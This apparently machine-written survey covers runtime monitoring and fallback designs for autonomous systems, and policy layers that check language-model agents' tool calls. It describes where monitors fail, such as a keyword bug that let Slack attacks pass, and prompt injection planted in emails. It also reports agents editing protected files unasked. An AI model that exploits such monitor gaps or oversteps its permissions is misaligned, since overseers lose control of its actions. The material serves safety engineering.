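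Unlike in the original cruise-control program, the engineers here have no unrestricted proof. The published results don't show which of the nine assumptions the property needs, so the engineers have to treat a violation of any of them as the loss of the guarantee.

To test the monitor, the team made the mast fail. The agent sent the command to open it, but the mast stayed shut and the expected belief never arrived. The monitor reported an error when the agent sent its next command, to turn the wheels. The monitor's average response time was about 0.68 milliseconds per event.

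### What a monitor can miss

The monitor did not report the mast's failure when it happened, even though its average time was only 0.68 milliseconds. A "cause" constraint specifies what the next relevant event must be but sets no time limit. If the agent had waited for the mast before doing anything else, there might have been no next event and no alarm. Versions of trace expressions that include time already exist, and could require the mast to open within, say, 30 seconds.

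Even a prompt alarm may leave too little time to act. *Increasing Confidence in Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Ferrando and Cardoso, 2021) gives the example of a drone: an alarm when its battery is nearly empty is useless if the drone is far from its base. The paper's solution is to use a model of the battery to predict whether the charge will last for the rest of the mission and the flight home. This prediction relies on another assumption, that the battery model is right.

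Another solution is to check a command before the robot carries it out. *ROSMonitoring in Action* (Paltrinieri and Ferrando, 2026) describes a monitor that does this for long-running operations, such as driving somewhere or moving an arm. ROS 2, the current version of ROS, splits each operation across five communication channels. The monitor links messages from the same operation, so it can track, for instance, whether a journey is still in progress.

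The monitor was tested on a simulated robot with wheels and an arm. Separate programs control the two, and neither has full information about the other. The monitor allows the robot to set off only if the arm is in one of two compact positions. During the journey, it rejects new commands to move the arm or open the gripper. In one test, the robot was two metres into a five-metre journey, carrying a box, when it received a command to open the gripper. It dropped the box when the test was run without the monitor, but kept hold of it and continued driving when the monitor was running.

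Paltrinieri and Ferrando tried two scenarios, and neither included a journey that the monitor should have blocked. The three rules also appear to leave a gap. If the arm receives a command just before the journey starts, it may still be in its compact position when the monitor checks it. The robot can then set off, and the arm will move during the journey without breaking any of the rules. A monitor can miss a problem if the property it checks is wrong, so these properties need the same tests as any other specification.

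Checking each message before passing it on also takes time. In a benchmark of very short operations, the median run took 6.5 times as long with the monitor. With a single pair of components, each operation took roughly 5 to 8 milliseconds longer. That delay hardly matters for a five-metre drive but could matter for frequent, rapid commands. The benchmark used a checker that approved everything, so checking a real property may add to the delay.

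Sensor errors are a problem as well as timing, because a monitor compares the assumptions with what the sensors report. If the car's sensors miss a stopped lorry, the agent continues to believe that it is safe, the driver accelerates, and the events still satisfy the "when" constraint.

Some sensor faults are easy to detect. In *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems*, Fisher, Collins and colleagues describe a sensor that should send 20 readings a second but slows to 10. A sensor that has lost its calibration and sends wrong readings on time is harder to detect, because the system needs a description of what correct data look like. The Mars rover's check on wind speed uses a very simple description. It would catch a reading of −3, but not a reading of 3 during a storm.

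Simulated sensors and machinery can hide these faults. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a robotic arm for catching space debris. Its engineers wrote 20 requirements and used Dafny and ROSMonitoring to check the system. The monitors detected faults that the engineers had deliberately introduced, which shows that they can catch failures the engineers had thought of. Tests with physical equipment then revealed problems that the engineers had apparently not anticipated, involving requirements that had seemed satisfied in simulation.

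No one can generate a monitor for an unwritten assumption, and EAASL only reduces this problem. In AJPF's Java environment, new observations arrive only when the agent acts or sleeps, whereas real traffic can change at any time. The EAASL constraints omit this difference, and the monitor accepts changes in belief between actions, so it will never report such a change as a violation. Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues also had not yet proved that the Java environment behaves exactly as the trace expression describes. Their conclusion that the real system meets their expectations as long as the monitor reports nothing is therefore too strong. It holds only for the expectations they wrote down, and only as far as the sensors can detect.

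Existing safety documents are a good place to look for more assumptions. Schirmer (2025) shows how to turn aviation safety documents into monitors for unmanned aircraft. For language-model agents, *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026) proposes an interface that makes explicit the assumptions about what each monitor can observe and control.

Even with perfect sensors, a monitor cannot refute some assumptions while the system is running. An example is the assumption that an event will eventually happen. The monitor has recorded only a finite sequence of events, and the expected one could still come later. Some versions of temporal logic therefore have a third verdict, "inconclusive", besides true and false.

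| Property | Can a finite record show it is true? | Can a finite record show it is false? |
|---|---|---|
| The mast eventually opens | Yes, once it opens | No |
| The driver always accelerates only when it is safe | No | Yes, at the first violation |
| The car always eventually believes that it is safe or braking | No | No |

The last row is the main part of the cruise-control property. AJPF can prove it by searching for loops, but a monitor that receives only events can neither prove nor disprove it. The monitor in the study instead checks the assumptions, which forbid particular events at particular times.

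Other proofs rely on assumptions that do contain "eventually", such as that the rescue robot will eventually believe the rubble is clear. Even after the robot has been lifting for six hours, this assumption could still turn out to be true. Engineers would have to set a deadline to make it useful at runtime. If the robot missed the deadline, the operators would know that the rescue is not going as planned, though the original assumption might still be true.

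### Monitors as a substitute for verification

Michael Fisher, who helped develop both AJPF and these monitors, has warned against relying too much on runtime verification. In slides from September 2021, also called *Verifying autonomous systems*, he criticises a practice he considers far too popular, in which engineers build an autonomous system, let it act freely, and use a monitor to flag anything bad that it does or is about to do. Fisher argues that engineers need to verify why a system makes its decisions. He would keep monitoring as one method among several, alongside a verified agent that makes the high-level choices.

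The objection is strong. A monitor can report that a car is about to hit something, but by then the car may have no safe option left. The report also gives no reason to expect the car to decide better next time.

Fisher had argued two months earlier, in the paper with Ferrando and Cardoso, that a monitor can support a proof instead of replacing it. Once engineers have verified an agent under certain assumptions, they can produce monitors for those assumptions with little extra work. An alarm then means that the conditions of the proof or of the system's approval no longer hold. The paper also supports monitors that check safety directly, for example by checking whether a factory robot keeps its distance from people. Engineers can estimate in advance whether it will, but the robot may still come too close.

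This answers the objection only if the proof covers the situations that matter. For example, the changed cruise-control program has both a proof and a monitor, but the driver can still crash the car.

The monitor itself can also be faulty. Goodloe argues in *Challenges in High-Assurance Runtime Verification* that runtime verification can protect a system that engineers cannot assure by conventional means, but only if they can trust the monitor. One way to build that trust is to verify the monitor too. In *Safe-ROS*, ordinary navigation software drives an inspection robot around a nuclear site, and a separate Gwendolen agent must stop the robot when it detects an obstacle within 5 centimetres. The researchers used AJPF to verify this agent and Dafny to verify its connection to the rest of the robot. They then tested the whole system in simulation and in a laboratory.

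This resembles the practice Fisher criticises, because unverified software makes the ordinary decisions and another component monitors for problems. Here, though, that component is a small, verified agent that can stop the robot. The agent's proof does not cover sensor data processing or ROS messages, so the robot could still hit an obstacle that its laser scanner missed. It also does not show that 5 centimetres is enough. At one metre a second, the robot would cover that distance in a twentieth of a second.

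## Responding when an assumption fails

An alarm from a monitor is useful only if the system then does something different. Engineers have to choose that response in advance, because there may be only seconds to act. Each of the main options needs something that may be missing when the alarm goes off:

| Response | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Switch to a fallback | A fallback that works in the current conditions, and enough time or space for it to work |
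| Restrict the agent, for example by lowering its top speed | Limits within which the agent is still safe |
| Recompute the guarantee | An up-to-date model, and a safe way to wait for the result |
| Hand over to a person | Someone who is available, understands the situation and has time to act |
| Stop | A safe place or state to stop in |

### Switching while there is still room

The Simplex architecture, from the 1990s, lets engineers use a main controller they cannot verify, such as a neural network. They add a simpler, verified controller and a decision module that switches between the two. The module lets the main controller run only while the simpler one could still keep the system safe if it took over.

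*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines this condition precisely. A state is admissible if it satisfies every safety limit, and recoverable if the simple controller can keep the system within those limits from that state onward. A car travelling at 20 metres a second, one metre from a wall, is in an admissible state because it hasn't hit anything, but the state is not recoverable. The decision module therefore has to switch to the simple controller while the car's state is still recoverable, well before the car breaks a safety limit.

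Suppose the fallback is to brake to a halt. If the car is travelling at speed v, brakes at rate a, and takes time t to start braking, it needs a distance of

vt + v²/2a

At 20 m/s, with a half-second delay and braking at 5 m/s², the stopping distance is 10 + 40 = 50 metres, so the switch must act with at least that much distance left.

In practice, the decision module needs a little more distance because it checks only at intervals. If it checks every tenth of a second, the car can travel another 2 metres before the next check, so the module has to switch at 52 metres. If the main controller might also be accelerating the car at 3 m/s², the car could be going faster by the next check, so the module has to switch at about 53.4 metres. Engineers commonly calculate this margin from the fastest possible change in the system's state and the time between checks.

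The decision module can also return control to the main controller once the system is safe and stable, as *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes. Requiring a wider margin for switching back than for switching away helps keep control from passing back and forth every few moments.

A fallback can be very simple. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the F-16 fighter's automatic ground-avoidance system as an example of Simplex, and its fallback is to roll the wings level and pull up. The same paper describes a disagreement about how much engineers need to verify. Some put most of the effort into verifying the fallback, the monitor and the switch, while others want a design that is safe even with an unverified fallback.

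*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) takes the second approach and replaces the advance proof of the fallback with checks at runtime. This allows engineers to use fallbacks that are too complicated to verify. In one case study, neural networks controlling groups of F-16s occasionally give unsafe commands, but the architecture still prevents collisions. However, the safety argument now depends entirely on the runtime checks, so they have to be correct and fast enough.

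### The fallback's own assumptions

The 50-metre figure assumes that the car can brake at 5 m/s². If a wet road allows only 4 m/s², the car needs 10 + 50 = 60 metres. If the switch acts at 50 metres, the car will hit the obstacle at about 9 m/s, even though the monitor, the switch and the brakes all work as designed.

One solution is to switch at 60 metres in all weathers, which means braking earlier than necessary on dry roads. Another is to limit the car to 18 m/s. At that speed it needs 9 + 40.5 = 49.5 metres to stop on a wet road, so the original 50-metre threshold would be safe again. But the car has to slow down before it meets an obstacle. Neither solution will help if it is already 55 metres away at 20 m/s when the road becomes wet.

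The same trade-off affects Simplex systems in general. According to *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), engineers can precompute switching conditions that are quick to check, but the guarantee depends on how accurately they estimate the recoverable states. If their estimate is too cautious, the fallback will interrupt the main controller needlessly.

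The fallback also has to be running. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that Simplex is safe only if the simple controller and the decision module both run in every control cycle. A fault in the operating system can crash either component, even if engineers have proved that the component's code is correct.

ASTM's aviation standard F3269-21, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), covers designs of this kind under the name run-time assurance. The main parts of such a design are an input manager, a safety monitor, a switch and a recovery function, which is the fallback. The standard is meant to help developers gain approval for software they cannot certify by traditional methods, including software whose source code they don't have. Developers can also upgrade the main function later with fewer changes to the approval.

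Under the standard, a separate safety assessment determines how rigorously developers must assure each part. A person may serve as the recovery function. The standard does not cover the integration of hardware and software, so developers must handle problems such as operating-system crashes separately.

### Deriving the checks from the proof

In the wet-road example, the engineers' model of braking was wrong. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) describes a way to check at runtime whether a system still matches the model in its proof. The method derives the checks from that model, so engineers don't have to write them separately.

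The proof is about a formula of the form

A → [α\*]S

Here α is one round of the system's operation, in which the controller makes a decision and the physical world then responds. The star means any number of rounds. The formula means that if the assumptions A hold at the start, the safety condition S holds after every possible run of the model.

As the real system operates, it takes readings before and after each round and checks whether any run of α could lead from the old readings to the new ones. If this is possible every time, the system's actual behaviour is one of the runs that the proof covers, so S holds. The method translates this condition into an arithmetic formula in advance and proves the translation correct, so the running system only has to put its readings into the formula. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends the method to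 systems that cannot measure everything in the model.

Platzer's *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) illustrates this with a bouncing ball. The model assumes that the ball loses no speed when it bounces, and the proof shows that it never rises above its starting height. One of the derived checks requires the ball to leave the ground exactly as fast as it arrived. A ball dropped from 1 metre lands at about 4.4 m/s. If it rebounds at 3.5 m/s, as a real ball might, it fails the check.

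The assumption is false, but the ball is not about to break the safety condition, because it will rise only to about 0.6 metres. Platzer assumed a perfect bounce to keep the formulas short. A proof that allowed for any loss of speed would produce a check that real balls pass. Proving the most general result possible before deriving the checks is therefore worthwhile, because every unnecessary assumption can cause a false alarm.

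ModelPlex produces two kinds of monitor. A controller monitor checks each decision before the machinery acts on it, and can reject the decision and trigger a fallback. A model monitor checks whether the world behaved as the model predicted. The braking car should lose 0.5 m/s every tenth of a second on a dry road, but it loses only 0.4 m/s on the wet road, so a model monitor would raise an alarm almost immediately.

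By then, though, the car is already using its fallback and is 10 metres short of the distance it needs. The alarm correctly signals that the proof no longer applies, but the car has nothing better to switch to. For the alarm to come in time, the car would have to estimate the road's grip before an emergency, perhaps from a rain sensor or earlier, gentler braking.

ModelPlex's formulas also use exact real numbers, which computers cannot generally handle. Another tool, VeriPhy, turns the formulas into machine code and proves each step of the conversion. This prevents the kind of mismatch between exact and machine arithmetic that caused the bug in Bentley's binary search.

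### Trials in the air and on the runway

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen et al., 2026) reports tests of a fallback on a modified F-16 in September 2024. The software, Guardrails, repeatedly predicts what would happen if the aircraft immediately began the fallback, a level 180-degree turn. It uses this prediction to calculate a safety margin, which is zero when the turn would only just keep the aircraft within its limits.

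Guardrails blends the pilot's commands with the fallback's instead of switching abruptly:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × fallback's command

The weight λ is e^(−βh), where β is a positive number that the engineers choose. When h is large, λ is close to zero and the pilot has almost full control. When h reaches zero, λ is 1 and the fallback takes over completely.

A human pilot tried to break limits on altitude, position and g-force. Guardrails completed all 14 planned tests over five flights. It kept the aircraft out of the restricted airspace and within its altitude limits, which in one test were 18,700 and 22,700 feet.

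The aircraft exceeded its g-force limits by fractions of a g. Guardrails had kept the commanded g-force within the limits, but its model represented the aircraft's response as a simple lag. The real response was more complicated, and the aircraft overshot. This is the same kind of mistake as in the wet road case, though with much milder results. Singletary and colleagues suggest adding a margin or using a better model.

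Blending had a drawback too. When the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit, the aircraft bobbed up and down as control shifted between the pilot and the fallback. A stronger fallback would reduce this but leave the pilot with less control.

NASA has tested a wider range of responses on a drone with eight motors. *Testing a Run-Time Assurance Framework Coupled with Integrated Risk Mitigation Capabilities* (Ancel, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes 61 flights in which the system only recorded what it would have done, followed by 54 in which it could command the autopilot.

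| Problem | Response |
|---|---|
| Navigation fails, or less than 200 seconds of flying time remains | Land immediately |
| The pilot's radio link fails | Fly to an assigned landing place |
| An obstacle is less than 50 feet (15 metres) away | Hover, so that the pilot can take over |
| The drone might fall on people | Carry on, fly to the landing place or land immediately, depending on the likelihood and the expected harm |

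If several problems occur at once, landing immediately takes priority over flying to the landing place, which takes priority over hovering. A separate component checks that the chosen response is possible. Hovering requires working navigation, and flying to a landing place also requires valid coordinates. The drone needs the pilot's permission to resume its planned route, but it is always allowed to land immediately.

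In the two flights the paper describes in detail, the system chose the responses its rules called for. At one point the drone was between two simulated buildings and over a simulated dense crowd. The system rejected hovering and began to land. The pilot took over within seconds, so the flight did not show whether landing there would have been safer than leaving the area. Ancel and colleagues say that the simulated hazards were good for verification but did not achieve full validation.

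All three responses also relied on the drone's ordinary autopilot, which nobody had assured to a high standard. If the autopilot could no longer control the drone, the system would have had no fallback. The paper says that a complete version would need an independent, highly assured controller.

An aircraft that stops on the ground as a fallback can block a runway. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) presents a taxiing system from Collins Aerospace that can slow down before it resorts to stopping. A neural network estimates the position of the centre line from camera images, and monitors make their own estimates from GPS, conventional image processing and motion sensors. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network time to improve its estimate.

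To provoke errors, the team trained the network only on morning images and then used it at four in the afternoon. The monitors intervened to keep the aircraft safe. The slides show how the design works but give no failure rates, so they don't establish its reliability.

Cofer also asks whether engineers can always build a monitor and a fallback that are easier to verify than the network. They can for taxiing, because GPS provides a separate estimate of the aircraft's position. This is harder for tasks such as recognising pedestrians, where the best available method may itself be a neural network. Cofer's *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes a similar design for avoiding other aircraft. A neural network and a backup planner each generate a route, and a runtime component checks both against the other aircraft's predicted path before selecting one.

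### Recomputing the guarantee during operation

Sometimes the system can carry on safely under a revised guarantee. A self-adaptive system monitors itself and its surroundings and changes its behaviour while running. *Perpetual Assurances for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Weyns, Bencomo and colleagues, 2019) argues that such a system needs new evidence throughout its life. The system can use its observations to update a formal model and then verify the updated model.

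These models often include probabilities. Suppose a waste-disposal robot must pick up an item with a probability of at least 99 percent. Its gripper works on 80 percent of attempts, and its plan allows up to three attempts. If the attempts are independent, all three fail with probability 0.2³, or 0.8 percent, so the robot meets the requirement. If the gripper wears and works on only 70 percent of attempts, the probability that all three fail rises to 0.3³, or 2.7 percent, which is too high. The robot can meet the requirement again by adding a fourth attempt to its plan, which lowers the probability of failure to about 0.8 percent.

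A probabilistic model checker such as PRISM does this kind of calculation for much larger models. Izzo and colleagues propose that an agent, while it runs, use its PRISM model to predict the results of its choices. If more than one plan could apply, PRISM can calculate the lowest and highest probabilities of success across those choices.

The new result is only as accurate as the new probabilities. If the robot's 70 percent success rate comes from seven successes in ten attempts, the true rate could easily be 60 percent, and all four attempts would then fail about 2.6 percent of the time. The attempts may also not be independent. For example, if an item is stuck to the floor, all four will probably fail.

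Verification also takes time. The gripper calculation is almost instant because its formula is already known and only one number has changed. A new kind of fault may require a new model, and building one can take hours, as it did for Yang and Holvoet's largest warehouse example.

Weyns and colleagues say that new evidence must be ready before the system does anything that the old evidence does not cover. A satellite might be able to hold its position for an hour while it waits. A car at 20 m/s covers 50 metres in 2.5 seconds, so it would have to slow down or stop before recomputing. Weyns and colleagues also want the checking not to interfere with the system's normal work, and note that a model checker used this way would itself need certification.

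### Handing over to a person

A person can handle situations the designers did not foresee, but needs time to understand them. If the driver of the braking car takes three seconds to react, instead of the automatic system's half-second, the car travels 60 metres before it starts to brake. It needs 100 metres in total to stop, so the alarm has to come twice as early.

NASA's drone reduces this pressure by hovering until the pilot takes over, although its battery limits how long it can wait. The tests were also an easy case for handover, because the team had planned each route to trigger particular hazards and the pilot was ready for them. A pilot who had watched hundreds of uneventful flights might respond more slowly.

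### Software agents and actions that cannot be undone

Stopping a software agent can leave a system in an unsafe state. Suppose an agent has to refund a customer and then mark the order as refunded. If a monitor stops it between the two steps, the customer has the money but the order is not marked as refunded. When someone restarts the task, the agent may issue a second refund.

The right response depends on what the agent has already done:

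- **Changes inside a system that keeps earlier versions.** Rollback can restore the earlier files or database records, provided nobody else has since made changes that depend on them.
- **Actions that a second action can offset.** A company can ask for a mistaken payment back, but the recipient may already have spent it.
- **Actions with no remedy.** Nobody can make a recipient forget a confidential email.

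In Simplex terms, the agent is in a recoverable state just before it sends the email but not afterwards. The check therefore has to come before the action, and it makes sense to put irreversible steps as late in a task as possible. The fallback could be a short, fixed program that completes or reverses the current step. It would need a reliable record of finished steps, stored where the agent could not alter it.

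Pausing a task keeps more options open than cancelling it, but conditions can change during the pause. A price may rise, or a customer may withdraw permission, so the agent should check its assumptions again before it resumes.

Another option is to let the agent continue with less freedom. Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, define four levels of autonomy:

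| Level | What the agent may do |
|---|---|
| Suggest | Recommend actions, each of which a person must approve |
| Plan | Propose a whole plan, which a person must approve |
| Execute | Act within set limits, and refer a case to a person when its confidence is low |
| Delegate | Act alone within its limits and report afterwards |

After an alarm, operators could move an agent from "delegate" to "suggest" until they understood the cause. Moving it only to "execute" might not be enough, because at that level the agent asks for help only when its confidence is low. Tuan and Sanyal describe an agent that checked a Vietnamese bank's new customers against a United Nations sanctions list and missed two matches because a faulty rule removed the accents from Vietnamese names. A test exposed the fault while the agent was running in shadow mode, alongside the bank's real process. An error like this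 can produce a wrong answer without lowering the agent's confidence.

Tuan and Sanyal argue that requiring approval for everything creates bottlenecks and passes verification to reviewers who may lack the necessary expertise. Their experiments compare ways of generating test cases, so they do not measure how well reviewers perform. But the workload is easy to estimate. If an agent asks for approval 200 times a day and a proper check takes two minutes, one reviewer needs almost seven hours a day. A reviewer with less time has to skip some checks or approve requests without reading them properly.

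Even careful reviewers can miss problems, as the participants in Siu and colleagues' capture-the-flag experiment did. Judging an agent's request differs from judging a specification, but both involve looking for a harmful possibility in something that seems reasonable. Operators can reduce reviewers' workload by requiring approval only for actions that are irreversible or outside the agent's usual limits. They can also insert a few requests they know to be harmful, block them from taking effect, and count how many the reviewers approve.

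## Checking the actions of language-model agents against rules

To require approval only for an agent's riskier actions, operators need software that recognises those actions before they take effect. For language-model agents, this software is also the part engineers can verify, because the model checking that works on BDI agents does not work on a language model's decisions.

AJPF can explore a BDI agent because the agent chooses from a short list of plans, receives a few true-or-false observations, and often returns to a state AJPF has already explored. A language-model agent has no plan rules to explore. Its neural network uses the text so far to calculate probabilities for what comes next, and that text can include anything, even an email from an attacker. If a model divides text into fragments from a vocabulary of 50,000, a message of ten fragments can take about 10⁴⁷ forms, whereas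 the cruise-control agent had 16 possible inputs. The text also grows with every step, so the agent rarely returns to an earlier state, and the search would not end.

The alternative is to assume that the model might attempt anything and to check each attempt. An agent affects the world through tool calls, which are requests to other software to, for example, send an email or delete a file. A layer between the model and its tools can compare each call with a policy, a set of rules about what to permit. *Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems* (2026) takes this approach and treats the agent as an untrusted component outside the enforcement layer. According to AWS, Amazon's cloud business, the approach scales only if the policies are easier to reason about than the agent's behaviour. They usually are, since a policy may have a few dozen rules in a language designed for analysis. But a proof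 about the policy covers only what the agent is allowed to do, and doesn't show that the agent will choose well among the permitted actions. Fisher made the same objection to relying on monitors.

### From a tool call to a decision

The layer handles each call in four steps:

1. **Record.** It intercepts the call before the tool runs and keeps it with the earlier calls and their results.
2. **Translate.** It turns the call into an event that the rules can refer to. For example, a call to a "delete" tool becomes destructive(a), where a identifies what the agent wants to delete.
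3. **Evaluate.** It checks whether the new event, together with the history, breaks a rule.
4. **Respond.** It allows the call, blocks it, or asks a person.

A rule that destructive actions need earlier approval looks like this:

□ ∀a ( destructive(a) → ◆ approved(a) )

Here ∀a means "for every a", and ◆ means "at some point in the past". In words, whenever the agent takes a destructive action on something, someone must already have approved it. Because ◆ refers to the past, the monitor can decide at once. The monitor raises an alarm when it finds

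destructive(a) ∧ ¬◆ approved(a)

which is a destructive action with no earlier approval.

*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule to a recorded run with four calls. The agent searches a database, reads from it, calls a tool to confirm a deletion, and then carries out the deletion. The first two calls produce no events, the third produces an approval event, and the fourth produces a destructive-action event. The run raises no alarm because the approval came before the deletion.

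The rule's meaning depends on what *a* stands for. In this test, the translation dropped the file names and used the run number for *a*, so one approval covered every later risky action in the same run. An agent with permission to delete one draft could then have deleted everything else. To prevent that, *a* has to identify the particular item.

The translation can also be wrong, even when the rule and the monitor work correctly. Kekatos and colleagues sorted tools by keywords in their names. One keyword for approval was "ack", short for "acknowledge", which also matched the last letters of "slack". The monitor therefore treated "invite user to Slack" as an approval and raised no alarms for the rest of the run. Correcting this raised the share of successful attacks that the monitor flagged in the Slack tests from 40.3 to 63.9 percent.

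Some policy languages cannot express the approval rule because they evaluate each request on its own. For example, Cedar, a language from AWS, always gives the same answer to the same request, whatever happened before (InfoQ, 2026). AWS's newer Dogwood adds conditions on the history, so a rule can require approval before an action, keep a running total below a limit, or stop an agent from contacting outsiders after it has read confidential data.

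### Four places to put the check

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent-C, a system that checks an agent's tool calls against rules while the model is writing them. In one example, a shop's customer-service agent handles a customer's request to return a camera. Under another guardrail, the agent looked up the order without checking who the customer was. Agent-C's rule requires that the agent first find the customer by email address, and that the order exist and belong to that customer.

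Agent-C turns the rule and the history into a logical formula and gives it to an SMT solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all be true together. If the proposed call would break the rule, Agent-C makes the rejected choice less likely and the model tries again. With open-weight models, Agent-C can go back and change a single argument. Commercial providers do not reveal all of their models' probabilities, so Agent-C has to request the whole call again.

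ContrAgent, presented in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026), checks an agent's calls before they run. Its contracts separate assumptions from guarantees, much as Zave and Jackson separate K from S. A contract might assume that a company's policy service supplies valid authorisation data, and guarantee that the agent refunds no more than the authorised amount. If the limit is $42 and the agent proposes a refund of $50, ContrAgent rejects the call as a violation of the guarantee. If the service supplies invalid data, ContrAgent reports a failed assumption instead, so operators know to look for the fault outside the agent.

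Each contract also specifies what to do about a violation: block the call, redirect it to a safer one, or refer it to a person. The agent receives a short explanation, for example that it must check the policy before issuing a refund. Some contracts require a later action, such as a confirmation after each refund. At the end of the session, ContrAgent reminds the agent of any outstanding actions and records a failure if the agent still does not comply. Before enforcing the contracts, ContrAgent checks them for conflicts, since two reasonable rules can be impossible to satisfy together.

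**After a trial run.** When an agent can run any command on a computer, the name of a call is a poor guide to its effects. A command that starts a Python script could read a password file and send it to a stranger. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) therefore runs each command in a disposable layer over the file system. It records which files the command reads and writes, and holds the command's network requests until it has checked them. Tether makes the changes permanent if the policy permits everything the command did, and otherwise discards them.

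Tether also gives every file a label, such as "public" or "sensitive", and updates the labels as data moves. Suppose a company's inventory is sensitive and a status report is public:

| Command | Decision | Label of the report afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Upload the report to an outside site | Allow | Public |
| Copy the inventory over the report | Allow | Sensitive |
| Upload the report to the same site | Block | Sensitive |

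The first and third commands are identical, so checking the command alone could not distinguish them. The method also works if the agent passes the data through several temporary files.

Tether's policy is written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. Sistla and colleagues proved seven properties of the policy they tested, for every starting state and for permitted sequences of any length. For example, a model that starts with no secret data never receives any, and the agent cannot gain administrator rights after reading sensitive or untrusted data. These proofs are the closest counterpart to AJPF's exhaustive search, but they apply to the policy rather than the agent.

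They also assume that Tether correctly translates what a command did into events. If it missed an unusual way of copying a file, the copy would keep its "public" label and the agent could upload it. Sistla and colleagues tested the translation by generating random sequences of file operations, carrying them out in different ways, and comparing Tether's results with the known right answers. Howard and colleagues relied on a similar comparison between a program and its model.

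NVIDIA's OpenShell runs agents in sandboxes, which are isolated environments with limited access. A supervisor outside the agent's workload checks outgoing requests. Before the agent starts, a separate policy prover uses an SMT solver to look for ways the permissions could let data leave the sandbox, or let the agent write where it was meant only to read. For example, a policy might allow the agent to download from a code-hosting site but also give one program unrestricted access to that site. The agent could then use that program to upload data. A few test requests might miss this, but a solver can consider every request the policy permits.

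Sistla and colleagues say that OpenShell's solver can also check policy containment, which means that one policy permits nothing another forbids. According to NVIDIA, an agent that runs into a restriction can propose a new policy for a person to approve. A containment check would show whether the proposal exceeds a limit the person has already set. But these checks consider single actions, so they could confirm that copying a file and uploading a report are each permitted without revealing that the two together leak the inventory.

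### What a score of 100 percent means

The published tests of the first three systems use different tasks and measures, so the figures do not rank them:

| System and test | Safety result | Effect on useful work |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-C with Claude Sonnet 4.5, customer service for a shop and an airline | Conformance to the policy rose from 77.4 to 100 percent | Tasks completed within the policy rose from 71.8 to 75.2 percent |
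| Agent-C with GPT-5, same tests | Conformance rose from 83.7 to 100 percent | Tasks completed within the policy rose from 66.1 to 70.6 percent |
| ContrAgent with Gemini 2.5 Flash, seven kinds of customer service | Forbidden tasks correctly blocked rose from 32 to 98 percent | Permitted tasks completed fell from 91 to 90 percent |
| Tether, recorded runs of coding agents | Blocked all 344 attacks within its scope | Also blocked 74 of 1,590 harmless runs, or 4.7 percent |

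For Agent-C, 100 percent conformance means that the agent's actions never broke the written rules. An agent that made no tool calls could get the same score on rules like these, so the score is only informative alongside the share of tasks completed. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, about a quarter of the tasks still failed.

A written rule can also differ from the policy it is supposed to express. In one of Kamath and colleagues' examples, the shop's policy requires refunds to go to the original payment method or to an existing gift card in the customer's account. The formula in the paper accepts the original method or any payment identifier containing "gift_card", without checking whose card it is. Unless another check catches the mistake, an agent could send a refund to a stranger's gift card and still conform fully. Kamath and colleagues call the formula a faithful translation, which suggests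 that such gaps are easy to overlook. The mutants and example traces used to test other specifications would work here too. For example, a tester could submit a refund to someone else's card and see whether the rule rejects it.

Other parts of a policy may never become rules. For the benchmark τ²-bench, Xiao and colleagues wrote 37 rules that software can check from the names, arguments and order of tool calls. They left out rules that depend on facts in the company's database. Conformance scores can also give a trivial rule as much weight as a serious one. Between 97 and 99 percent of Claude 3.7's successful runs broke a rule against writing to the user and calling a tool in the same turn. Few companies would worry about this violation as much as they would about an unauthorised refund.

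Tether's 100 percent figure covers only attacks in which it could trace every action. It excludes runs that used databases or background processes, though a stricter policy can block those outright. It also excludes attacks that consist of writing harmful code in a file the agent is allowed to edit, which no rule about the movement of data can catch. Sistla and colleagues count more than a fifth of the runs in each of their two benchmarks as requiring a judgement about content.

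The 4.7 percent is also uncertain. Sistla and colleagues refined their policy on benchmark traces until it no longer blocked too many harmless ones, so it may block more on unfamiliar tasks. But some of the 74 blocks were arguably right. In 50 cases the agent had edited a protected file without being asked to. Another 17 came from commands, such as a search of the whole disk, that opened secret files whether or not the agent used their contents.

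Even with these limits, fixed rules compare well with the obvious alternatives. Xiao and colleagues found that putting the rules in the agent's instructions blocked 94 percent of forbidden tasks but cut the completion of permitted ones to 64 percent. Having a second language model judge each call blocked 98 percent but cut completion to 24 percent. With a weaker model as the agent, written instructions blocked only 45 percent, while ContrAgent still blocked 98 percent. In the Tether study, a monitor based on a language model caught 91.6 percent of the attacks but also blocked 9.7 percent of the harmless runs. Giving the monitor Tether's policy reduced the false blocks to 3.5 percent but made it catch slightly fewer attacks.

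### Replaying recorded attacks through a monitor

Kekatos and colleagues tested how well a few general rules work without being tailored to each application. They replayed published recordings of agents through an unmodified version of MonPoly, an existing monitor. No agent ran during the study, so they checked every rule against the same behaviour.

Most of the recordings came from two benchmarks. In AgentDojo, an agent does banking, travel, office or Slack tasks, and an attacker plants instructions in something it reads, such as an email. STAC contains chains of calls that each look ordinary but end in a harmful step. The five rules all require earlier approval, for these kinds of action:

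- deleting or cancelling something
- switching off a protection
- moving money
- sending information out
- operating a device or changing its settings

The AgentDojo figures are for agents using GPT-4o, with no other defence:

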